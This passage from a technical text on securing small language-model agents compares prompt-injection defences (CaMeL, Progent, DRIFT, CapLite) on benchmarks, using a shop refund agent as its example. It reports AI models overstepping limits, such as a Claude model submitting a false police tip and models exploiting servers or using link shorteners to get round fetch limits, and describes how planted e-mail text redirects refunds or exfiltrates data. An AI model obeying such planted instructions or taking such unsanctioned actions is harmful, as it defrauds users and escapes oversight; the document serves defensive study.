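Because the rules refer to orders, cards and past events, they don't have to change when the model does. The LeanGuard team used one policy for all five Qwen models, and Reddy and colleagues put the same four checks around a cheap model and a frontier one. Yu and colleagues reused Gemma's ten airline rules with Llama-3.3-70B. The share of Llama's writes that broke the policy fell from 86.9 to 7.1 percent, and its task success rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent.

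The second figure is poor evidence that Llama can do the airline's work, although the rules did stop it from doing damage. Under the rules, Llama executed only 28 writes in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successful runs changed nothing. Changing nothing is often the right outcome. In the previous chapter, Kang and colleagues counted 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones the agent should refuse, so an agent that never changed a booking could score close to 48 percent.

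For a small agent, the practical lesson is that it need not write or even understand the rules that limit it. A strong model can draft them once, a person can review them, and a 4-billion-parameter model can then run under them for as long as the policy stands. At about a dollar per draft, the person's time is likely to be the main expense. Nobody in these studies tested a model under 10 billion parameters as the author, and there is little reason to use one. (Having a model write rules during each task is a different method, which the next chapter covers.)

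Some rules prevent an agent from completing much more of its ordinary work than others, even when the translation is sound. Yu and colleagues also tested their method on AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests. For its banking agent, the central rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. With the banking rules in place, the attack success rate fell from 46.5 percent to zero, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent still made a payment that the attacker had ordered, but to somebody already in the history.

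A similar set of rules for an agent in the workplace chat program Slack also cut successful attacks to zero, from 70.5 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. The Slack agent's normal work is to follow links and message people it has found by reading, and a rule that accepts only what the user has named blocks those along with the attacker's.

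## Keeping instructions hidden in data from steering the agent

Like the Slack agent, the refund agent finds legitimate information and planted instructions in the same places. Its model receives the user's request, the shop's rules and the contents of every e-mail as one text. No label in that text can force the model to treat one part as orders and another as information. The defences in this chapter therefore use code to separate orders from information. They block nearly all attacks, but with small models they also cause many legitimate tasks to fail.

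### How a planted instruction redirects a refund

Suppose a clerk at the shop asks the agent to refund the steel bottle in order W2890441 to card 4417 and to report what was wrong with it. To find out what was wrong, the agent reads the customer's e-mail, which complains about a leaking lid. Below the signature, somebody with access to the customer's account has added a notice that the payment provider has changed and that the refund for this order must go to card 9902.

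The model then outputs a correctly formatted call to `pay_refund` with the right order and bottle, and card 9902. The harness runs the call, and the model reports that it has paid the refund and that the lid leaked. The clerk has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

A monitor that compares the card in the call with the card on the order would refuse this call. But many tools have no such record. When an agent pays a new supplier or e-mails someone for the first time, the only difference between a legitimate call and a malicious one may be whether the recipient came from the user or from something the agent read.

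Warning the model about planted instructions helps, but not enough, because an attacker who can try again may still succeed. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that type commands into a computer. On tasks where attacks worked especially often, a warning in the prompt cut the share of compromised runs from 58.2 to 14.3 percent, averaged over five models.

### Planning first and reading later

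Most of the stronger defences have the model decide what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this plan-then-execute. The model sees only the clerk's request when it lists the tool calls it needs, and the harness runs only those calls. An e-mail the agent reads in the first step can't add a payment to the list.

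Planted text can still change the inputs of a planned payment. If the plan is to read the e-mail and refund the card it mentions, the agent can send the refund to a planted card number without departing from the plan.

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a related two-model design in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked example of what can still go wrong. An agent has some private notes and an e-mail to answer, and it plans to have the quarantined model draft a reply and then send it. The e-mail contains an instruction for the quarantined model to quote the notes. The plan runs exactly as written, and the reply is sent with the notes in it.

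The remedy is to track where each value came from. The harness tags the notes as private, and anything the quarantined model writes after reading them gets the same tag. Before the reply goes out, code blocks it if it is tagged private and addressed to an outsider.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined these ideas in 2025 in a system called CaMeL. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, the privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. If the clerk had asked for a refund to whichever card paid for the order, the program might look like this:

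```
mail  = read_email(order="W2890441")
fault = quarantined_model("What fault does this report?", mail)
order = look_up_order("W2890441")
pay_refund("W2890441", "steel bottle", order.card)
reply(fault)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It calls the tools and stores their results in variables such as `mail`, whose contents the privileged model doesn't see. Every value has tags listing its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The shop's policy could require the card in any refund to come from the order database. If a program took the card from `mail` instead, the interpreter would refuse the refund whatever the number was.

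The planted notice reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't move the money, though it can still mislead the clerk about the lid by corrupting `fault`.

Programs with conditions are harder to protect. When the clerk asks for a refund only if the bottle leaks, the e-mail has to influence whether the payment happens, so a dishonest e-mail can too. CaMeL's interpreter can fail to record this influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that a variable may keep its trusted tag even though untrusted text determined which branch of the program ran.

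The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the first pasted the summary into its instructions for the third. The third agent's privileged model treated those instructions as trusted and added a line to its program that e-mailed the data to the attacker. Passing the summary through a separate data channel fixed this. Anyone who splits a job among several copies of a small model would need the same precaution.

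### What CaMeL costs with larger models

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, a travel service, a workplace chat and an office with e-mail and files. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 user tasks and plants attackers' instructions where outsiders could realistically put them, such as in an e-mail. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was met, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

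In the original AgentDojo evaluation, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was far more secure than removing unneeded tools or marking untrusted text, with a fairly modest loss of utility. The developers worked mainly with large hosted models. Other teams have since measured larger losses. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed 35.4 percent of attacked tasks, compared with 48.3 percent without a defence, and used about seven times as many tokens. On AgentDyn, a test with more open-ended tasks, the agent completed none. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but with four of five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed.

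CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. On a set of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, and 13.4 points across the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. This requires it to foresee every case and know the exact format of every tool's output, which is likely to be difficult for a small model.

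### When a small model writes its own restrictions

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested how well small models work with CaMeL and three similar defences. It used 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and two larger ones, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for comparison. When a defence needed a model to plan, write rules or check something, the same model that ran the agent did this too. Each combination of model and defence was tested in 929 runs under attack, each of which paired a user task with an attacker's goal that required a tool call. The main attack was a fixed text from AgentDojo that poses as an important message.

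In each of the other three defences, a model writes down what the agent may do, and the harness enforces it.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the model turns the user's request into a list of permitted calls, such as `pay_refund` with card 4417, and revises the list as tool results arrive. Code classifies each revision as narrower or broader, and broader ones need approval. With GPT-4o in every role, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, even though the software approved every broader revision automatically. When a person reviewed the first list and every broader revision, no attack succeeded.

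IPIGuard, by An, Zhang and colleagues (2025), has the model plan its tool calls as a graph before it reads any data. The model may later add calls that only read data. Arguments that the plan leaves open, such as a card number, are a weak point, because the model fills them in after reading the data. To try to protect them, the harness lets the model "carry out" any instruction it has found in the data through a simulated call. An and colleagues hope that the model will then fill in the real arguments correctly.

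DRIFT starts with a planned sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. If the agent departs from the plan with a write call, a model judges whether the call still serves the user's request. Another model deletes suspicious instructions from tool results. In Li and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, the fixed plan alone cut successful attacks from 30.7 to 2.1 percent of runs, but it also cut completion of ordinary tasks from 63.6 to 43.2 percent. Allowing approved departures raised completion to 58.5 percent and attacks to 5.4 percent. Deleting suspicious instructions then reduced attacks to 1.4 percent.

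With the 15 open models, mistakes in these plans and permissions let attacks succeed. At least one attack succeeded with 14 of the models under Progent, 13 under IPIGuard and 11 under DRIFT. No attack succeeded with the other four models under DRIFT, but this is poor evidence of safety because those agents completed fewer than 10 percent of their tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, two of the defences increased the number of successful attacks, from 33 with no defence to 38 under Progent and 71 under IPIGuard.

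Progent's lists were often too strict as well as too loose. They blocked 25 to 77 percent of the write calls the agents attempted under attack, depending on the model.

CaMeL had the opposite problem. Its developers wrote its security policies, and the agent's model wrote only the program to run. If the program contained an error, it usually didn't run, so the attack and the task both failed. With 8 of the 15 models, more than 15 percent of runs ended without a working program, and with Granite-4.2-8B the figure was 68 percent. On one simple Slack task, the harness called Qwen3-1.7B 30 times for a program and never used a tool. Only 20 attacks succeeded in 13,935 runs, 17 of them with LFM2.5-2.6B.

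When the model makes mistakes, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT tend to fail open, while CaMeL tends to fail closed. Larger models did not reliably write better restrictions. In the Qwen3 family, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0 percent with the smallest model to 14.2 percent with the largest. Across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between a model's ability and any of these failure rates.

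This is consistent with the previous chapter, where models wrote usable rules for an airline and a shop. Those models worked from a handbook before any customer appeared, and code or people checked the rules. Here the model writes new restrictions for every request, nobody reviews them, and in Progent and DRIFT it can loosen them after reading the attacker's text. Xu and colleagues also didn't test a small agent under restrictions written by a much stronger model, and that setup might do better.

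### A refund in CapLite

CapLite, the defence that Xu and colleagues propose, leaves these security decisions to code. The clerk's request would go through it like this:

1. Code classifies the tools from their names and descriptions. `pay_refund` begins with "pay", which is on a list of verbs that change something, so it is a write tool. Its order, item and card arguments determine whom or what the call affects, so code will check them. Free text, dates and simple settings are exempt from that check.
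2. The Planner, a call to the small model, sees the clerk's request and the tool descriptions. It outputs one write call, `pay_refund` for W2890441, the steel bottle and card 4417. The harness commits to this call, and nothing that happens later can add another or change the order of the writes.
3. The Reader, the same model in another role, reads the customer's e-mail and the planted notice. If it now outputs a refund to card 9902, the harness refuses, because the Reader may only make read calls.
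4. The Binder fills any gaps the Planner left. It picks from a numbered list of values that code has extracted from the tool results, and it can't write a value itself. This plan has no gaps.
5. The Mediator, which is ordinary code, compares the order, the item and the card with the words and numbers in the clerk's request. All three match exactly, so it runs the refund.
6. The Reporter tells the clerk about the leaking lid.

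Suppose the clerk had asked for a refund to "the card on the order". The Planner would leave the card blank, and the agent would find 4417 in the database and 9902 in the e-mail. Neither number is in the request, so the Binder would have no acceptable candidate, and CapLite would ask the clerk to confirm a card. CaMeL's policy could accept the card from the database because the database belongs to the shop, whereas CapLite treats all tool results as untrusted.

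Code also checks the destination of a read call, because an attacker can use the call to steal data. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to the server, so an attacker can plant an instruction to add the contents of a private file to the end of an address on their own server and fetch it.

The design guarantees that injected text can't add a write or send one to a recipient, account or object that the user didn't mention or confirm. This holds even if the model obeys the attacker completely. The call can still be wrong. For example, if the clerk mentions two orders, the check accepts either order number.

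The guarantee also depends on the request being honest. In the original version of the shop, the agent worked through the returns mailbox without a clerk, so each customer's e-mail was the request. A thief who wrote in and named card 9902 would count as a user who had stated the card. That version needs a rule that compares the card with the order.

The word lists include "lookup" but not "look". Because the code denies any tool it can't classify, the shop would probably have to rename `look_up_order` before CapLite accepted it.

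### Security, completed tasks and price

The table gives the averages for all 15 models under the main attack. The attack counts are out of 13,935 runs.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 4.85% | 63,400 |
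| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 3.12% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 1.54% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 0.00% | 17,100 |

(A defence can complete a larger share of tasks under attack because AgentDojo pairs some tasks with more attacks than others.)

No attack succeeded against CapLite. On eight of the models, Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that names the exact tools to call and two attacks designed for CapLite's weak points, and these also failed. The agents still carried out at least one write in 24.4 percent of attacked runs, about as often as with CaMeL, so inaction alone doesn't explain the result. The result excludes 20 further pairs per model in which the attacker only wants a certain sentence in the agent's final answer. CapLite doesn't defend against those, and in one published example its Reporter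 repeated the attacker's sentence.

One run with Qwen3-8B shows how the defences differ. The task was to change a bank customer's password, but an attacker had planted an instruction to transfer money. The undefended agent and the one with DRIFT sent the attacker money. Progent blocked the transfer, and IPIGuard didn't make one. CaMeL stopped with an empty answer. CapLite had committed to the password change before reading anything, and carried it out.

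This protection lowers the average share of tasks completed under attack from 50.2 to 29.0 percent. The models differ widely, as these selected results show.

| Model | Attacks that succeed, undefended | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | With CaMeL | With CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 11.1% | 13.4% |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 12.4% | 68.3% | 16.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.6% | 80.9% | 29.6% | 35.1% |
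| Granite-4.2-8B | 31.9% | 56.0% | 7.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 84.4% | 36.5% | 33.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 38.4% | 63.4% | 55.5% | 42.0% |

CapLite barely reduces the number of tasks Qwen3-1.7B completes, because that model completed very few without it. The best small models complete less than half as many tasks with CapLite as without it. CaMeL did clearly better than CapLite with Gemma-4-12B, which usually wrote working programs and could use them to loop over records or act on what it found.

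A defence that stops fewer attacks may therefore be worth considering for a capable small model. With DRIFT, Qwen3.5-9B completed 73.6 percent of attacked tasks, more than twice as many as with CapLite, and 12 of the 929 attacks succeeded. That might be acceptable for an agent that files documents in folders, where a person can undo the damage, but not for one that pays refunds. Attacks that adapt would also succeed more often than these fixed ones did. When Ma and colleagues rewrote their attacks using feedback on which ones had worked, the attack success rate against DRIFT with GPT-4o-mini rose from 2.6 to 6.4 percent.

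An even simpler defence is to have the model choose the tools it needs based on the request, then remove the others. On eight of the models, this tool filter cut the attack success rate from 16.9 to 3.0 percent. With the filter, the agents completed more tasks under attack than with CapLite (31.2 against 26.1 percent) and used fewer tokens. But if the task needs `pay_refund`, the filter leaves it available to the attacker.

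### Which parts do the work

Xu and colleagues removed one part of CapLite at a time and repeated the main attack on the same eight models. Without any defence, 1,258 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

Without the Mediator and its filter on the Binder's candidates, 106 attacks succeeded, at least two with every model. The agents also completed 5.6 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, because they could now use recipients and record numbers they had found by reading. When the Mediator remained but the Planner could add writes after reading, 53 attacks succeeded, all with goals that used only values the user had mentioned. The Mediator and the ban on adding writes after reading each stop more than 90 percent of the attacks alone, but both are needed to stop them all.

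When the Binder wrote values freely instead of choosing from a list, no attacks succeeded, because the Mediator still checked the result, but completion fell by 2 points. Removing the Reporter cut completion by about half and had no effect on security.

The team also considered relaxing the requirement that the user state every value exactly, because people often describe a thing instead of giving its number. For example, a clerk might ask for a refund on "the bottle order from Tuesday". CapLite could accept a record whose description matches words in the request, but an attacker can plant a record with the same description. This attack worked in 23 of 103 trials. The looser rule also changed completion by only -2.1 to +3.1 points, depending on the model, so the team rejected it.

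### Why CapLite agents fail ordinary tasks

Without any attack, CapLite agents failed 1,046 of 1,455 tasks. Xu and colleagues compared the plans with correct solutions and assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The plan had missing or wrong write calls | 42.8% |
| Everything ran, but the task still failed | 38.4% |
| A tool returned an error | 10.5% |
| CapLite asked the user to confirm a value | 8.0% |
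| Another refusal | 0.2% |

Bad plans are the largest cause, and in most of them (354 of 448) the Planner had included no write. An ordinary agent that overlooks a step at the start can add it later. CapLite can't add a forgotten refund after reading the e-mail, because an agent that could do so could also add a refund the attacker asked for. In the second group, the most common failure was a wrong answer to a question that needed no write.

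The test counts every request for confirmation as a failure, although a real clerk could answer it. By a broader count, 123 of the failed runs included such requests. Even if all of those had succeeded, completion would have risen only from 28.1 to about 36.6 percent, still far below the 59.4 percent of undefended agents.

A better planner seems more promising. The Planner never sees untrusted text, so a shop could send that single call to a large hosted model and keep the small model for everything else. An and colleagues already allow IPIGuard to use a different model for planning, but nobody in these studies tried it with CapLite. Even with the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 in every role, CapLite completed 46.2 percent of attacked tasks, compared with 77.9 percent for the same model undefended. However good the planner is, a fixed list of calls can't repeat a step for each of an unknown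 number of invoices or make a refund depend on what the e-mail reports.

Workflows with one predictable write should be affected least. The refund needs a single call with three arguments, and a form that requires the clerk to enter all three would remove most of the reasons CapLite might fail.

### Why larger models fall for more attacks

Without a defence, the smallest models in the CapLite study were often the hardest to hijack. The table shows this for the study's two main model families. The last column is the attack success rate divided by the share of ordinary tasks completed.

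| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.5% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 12.4% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 19.5% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 29.9% | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 38.1% | 0.6% | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.5% | 8.1% | 0.16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 81.4% | 38.4% | 0.47 |

One possible explanation, as with the smaller Qwen agents in the LeanGuard tests, is that weak models obey the attacker as readily as stronger ones but then fail to complete the attacker's task. The Qwen3 figures fit this well, since attack success rises almost in step with success on ordinary tasks and the ratio between them hardly changes. But Gemma-4-E2B completes 38 percent of ordinary tasks and almost none of the attacker's, so something else must protect it.

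*INFUSE* offers some support for the idea that agents bungle some attacks. A model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions, and code separately checked for the damage the attacker wanted. The small Llama-3.2-3B was judged to have been influenced in 29.9 percent of runs, but the damage occurred in only 16.2 percent. For GPT-5 the figures were nearly equal, at 26.3 and 25.8 percent. The comparison is rough, since GPT-5.4 had a higher measured rate of damage than of influence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also warns that a low attack rate often means the model failed before producing anything usable.

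Another explanation is that larger models are better at following instructions, including planted ones. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues this without testing larger models. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) provides some evidence from models that only sort search results, a setting where a model needs little skill to do what the attacker wants. Larger Gemma-3 models were generally easier to hijack than smaller ones. The Qwen3 results were much less consistent, and in one set-up 99.9 percent of attacks succeeded against the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

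AgentDojo can run the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests. Doing this for every model would help separate the two explanations, since it would show which models can achieve those goals when a user asks for them.

In other tests, a model's size does not reliably predict its vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues found that the larger model was compromised less often in the Llama and Gemma-3 families but more often in the Qwen2.5 family. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded 47.0 percent of the time at 7 billion parameters and 42.5 percent at 14 billion, but only 27.1 percent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as good at the ordinary task. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. The model's family and training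 mattered more than its general ability. The CapLite results also contain an exception, since fewer attacks succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B than against Qwen3.5-4B.

A shop should therefore not take a low rate of successful attacks on a very weak model as a sign of resistance, and it should repeat its attack tests whenever it changes the model. Replacing an undefended Gemma-4-E2B with Gemma-4-12B would roughly double the tasks the agent completes, but it would also raise successful attacks from 6 to 357 out of 929. With CapLite around either model, none of the attacks succeed.

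## What the constraints miss and how to test them

CapLite stops a planted notice from redirecting a refund, but it would still issue a refund for a bottle that never leaked. Constraints in code check a tool call against rules and records. They miss harm when the rules permit it, when the agent causes it without a tool call, or when the records lack the fact that would show the call is wrong.

### Refunds that pass every check

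Suppose a customer changes her mind about a bottle and falsely claims that it leaks. The order is hers, it has arrived, the refund will go to the card she paid with, and she has clicked the confirmation button. The monitor allows the refund, and the shop loses $54.04.

ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, separates the structure of an action, which ordinary code can verify, from its meaning, which code can't fully capture. The paper also distinguishes least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, from least agency, which limits what it may decide without a separate check. The refund agent has few privileges if its one dangerous tool can only pay the original card, but it still decides alone who gets money. The shop could limit this by having staff check a photo of the leak before refunding any item over 30 dollars. ElBendary's argument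 is conceptual, so it doesn't show how many wrong refunds this would prevent.

The agent can also do harm in its reply. If it promises a customer 100 dollars, there is no tool call for a monitor to block. The attacks that still worked against LeanGuard did their harm through the reply. A harness can prevent most of this harm by having the model pick one of a dozen prepared replies and having code fill in the amounts. The agent then can't answer questions that no prepared reply covers, such as how to tighten a lid.

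Two calls that are each permitted can together cause a bad result. For example, the agent might send a replacement bottle on Monday and refund the same order on Thursday. A monitor that records earlier events can refuse the second call, but only if someone has anticipated the combination. A shop with seven write tools, like the one in *τ-bench*, has 49 ordered pairs of write calls and 343 sequences of three. One general rule may therefore work better than a list of bad combinations. Code could check, for instance, that the total value the shop has returned on an order, in goods and money, never exceeds what the customer paid.

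### A rule nobody wrote

Suppose the shop starts selling gift cards by e-mail. Its rules allow refunds only for orders with the status "delivered", and a gift card gets that status within seconds. The agent can then follow every rule and still refund gift cards that customers have already spent.

A similar omission let an agent send the police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites and servers. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

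Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, about an unsolved murder, had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

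The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and making destructive submissions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The company thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

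The missing boundary was a default refusal of write calls. Submitting a form changes something outside the agent, and the instructions listed forbidden actions instead of permitted ones, so anything the list left out was allowed. LeanGuard works the other way round and refuses any action that lacks a permit. Adding forms to the list in the prompt would have helped, but the model could still have ignored it. A browser tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have made the tip impossible, whatever the model wrote. (It would also have made much of the job impossible, since the model was supposed to perform tasks. Copies of the web pages on a private server would have allowed both.)

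The incident is poor evidence that smaller models are more dangerous. Larger Claude models took more technical actions in the same set of cases. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in a script on a university's server and used it to run commands there. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so nobody can compare rates between models.

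The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28. The police website's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators, so the damage was limited by a filter unrelated to the agent.

### Facts the agent can't see

A customer with a leaking bottle may already have got her money back through her bank. If only the accounting system records this, and neither the agent nor the monitor reads that system, a second refund looks correct to both.

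*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tests such cases in a simulated office. In one, a user asks the agent to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is a staffing and pay document that only managers and personnel staff may read. It is named "Team Reference Sheet", and nothing in the tool results shows the restriction. The test has 60 cases in which the requested action breaks a hidden rule and 60 similar ones in which it doesn't. People reviewed every transcript.

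The table shows how many of the 60 hidden rules each model broke, first without any policy and then with the office's general rules in the prompt. The last column covers Sentinel, a checker that had access to the hidden facts and judged the no-policy runs. Its totals include some violations in the supposedly safe cases.

| Model | Rules broken, no policy | Rules broken, policy in prompt | Violations Sentinel missed |
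|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 | 5 of 60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 | 5 of 61 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 | 4 of 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 | 16 of 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 | 7 of 59 |

Without a policy, the models could hardly have done better, because they lacked the fact that determined the right action and had been prompted to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

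The general rules cut violations from 95.3 to 40.7 percent, even though the models still couldn't see which files or people the rules applied to. The models presumably held back when something looked risky. This may have prevented legitimate work, but the test can't measure how much, because declining a safe request still counted as handling it safely. The rules hardly helped GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.4.

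Sentinel works as follows:

1. It keeps a record of people, documents and projects, with details such as who may read a document and whether a contact is still active.
2. When the agent reads a document, Sentinel adds it to a running list for that session.
3. Before a write call, Sentinel tries out the call on a copy of the record. For an e-mail, it draws a link from every document on the list to the recipient.
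4. It checks seven rules on the result, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The running list catches some harmful sequences. If the agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential financial report, and then tries to e-mail a partner a summary of both, Sentinel blocks the e-mail. In the shop, the same method would stop the agent from writing to a customer after it had read internal notes about suspected fraud, even if the reply was harmless and used nothing from the notes.

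Sentinel caught 267 of the 304 violations and wrongly blocked 5 of the 295 runs without a violation. A filter that looked only for suspicious content in the visible text, such as the word "salary" or an amount of money, caught 122 violations. In 10 of its 37 misses, Sentinel had asked the user, which the study counted as letting the action through.

These conditions are favourable because Wu and Gong wrote the cases, the rules and a complete record, whereas a real shop's record would have gaps. Sentinel caught 100 percent of the designed violations with the complete record, but only 86.8 percent on average after they deleted a random tenth of the people and documents, and 51.6 percent after they deleted half. Deleting just the most connected outside contact lowered the share caught by 23.3 percent.

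The gaps caused no false alarms, so Sentinel failed open, allowing actions that its constraints didn't cover. LeanGuard would fail closed if the database didn't return a field that its rules use, and would refuse the refund. But even a monitor that fails closed can't react to a bank's repayment if its rules don't include such repayments.

### Limiting the damage

Some limits reduce harm without requiring anyone to judge whether an action is right. One is isolation, such as running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. If the agent deletes everything or runs an attacker's program, the shop can delete the virtual machine. Another is a network allowlist, which lets the agent connect only to listed addresses. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) combines both in a design for coding agents. No instruction in a prompt can add an address to the list.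 Winninger estimates that a launcher of about 100 lines of code, plus traffic-filtering software, would provide most of the benefit on a personal computer, but has not tested how well the isolation holds.

An allowlist would block link-shortening services unless someone had listed one, but it can't prevent misuse of an address the agent needs. The refund agent, for example, must be able to reach the payment service, so it could still pay the wrong refund.

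Isolation also works only if it is configured correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate review of runs inside the company's isolation software. The company found no model that had broken through the boundary, but it did find several configuration errors that models had used. A shop should therefore test the boundary before each release. A short program inside the virtual machine could try to reach a forbidden address, and the release should stop if the program succeeds.

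Minimal permissions provide a second barrier if the monitor has a bug. The shop can give the agent a password for the payment service that permits refunds but no other transfers, and a password for the database that permits only reading. The payment service and the database then enforce these limits, so a mistake in the harness doesn't remove them.

A spending cap limits the loss even when every single refund looks fine. If the payment service refuses more than *C* dollars of refunds a day, and the shop takes *D* days to notice that something is wrong, then the total loss *L* satisfies

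$$L\le C\times D$$

With a daily cap of 2,000 dollars, a shop that notices the problem the next day loses at most 2,000 dollars. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the police tip, and a shop that took as long could lose 144,000 dollars. How well the cap limits losses therefore depends on how often the shop checks its totals. The cap can also block legitimate refunds. If a faulty batch of bottles goes out, the shop may owe hundreds of refunds at once, and someone will have to raise the cap.

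Undo works well for files and database entries because the harness can keep the old version. It works poorly for payments the shop has already sent, and not at all for a secret the agent has emailed to someone. The shop could hold each refund for a day before sending it, which would give staff time to cancel it but make customers wait a little longer.

### Asking a person

The value of human confirmation as a limit depends on what the person knows and how carefully they look. Wu and Gong argue that people who face many requests start to approve them without thinking. They add that the user in the onboarding case would have approved the sharing anyway, because she didn't know about the restricted file. Both points are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how people behave.

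The results for Progent are more encouraging, since the few attacks that still worked all failed once a person reviewed the agent's permissions. However, a reviewer in a security experiment has much more reason to be alert than a clerk who has already approved 300 correct refunds that day.

Winninger's experiment suggests how to make checking easier, although the reviewer was a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. The model looked for 11 hidden backdoors in a Python program of about 500 lines, checking one function at a time. It found 6 in ordinary code and 10 when the code followed strict conventions, had its rules written next to the functions they applied to, and came with a tool for looking up related functions. The biggest difference was in three backdoors that broke a program-wide rule. The model missed all three when the rules were in a separate document and it had no lookup tool.

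Eleven backdoors is a very small sample, and an earlier version of the test gave the opposite result, with 4 of 8 found in the improved set-up and 5 of 8 in the ordinary one. It would still be sensible to put the relevant facts next to the button. A clerk who sees only "Refund 54.04 dollars?" has to guess, but could check the request if the screen also showed the customer's message, the photo and her three refunds from last month.

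The shop should also ask its clerks to check fewer refunds. At 20 seconds each, checking 1,000 refunds takes more than five and a half hours, while checking the 50 largest or most unusual takes about 17 minutes. To find out how well the clerks check, the shop can add a few refunds it knows are wrong to the queue and count how many they catch.

### How to read a result of zero failures

A system may have no failures in a test because its design makes them impossible, or because none happened to occur. If code copies the card number from the order, nothing the model writes can change it. A thousand test runs add little to that argument, though they may reveal a programming error or a second tool that can pay out money. If a guard model stops all 1,000 attacks in a test, that result is the only evidence that it works.

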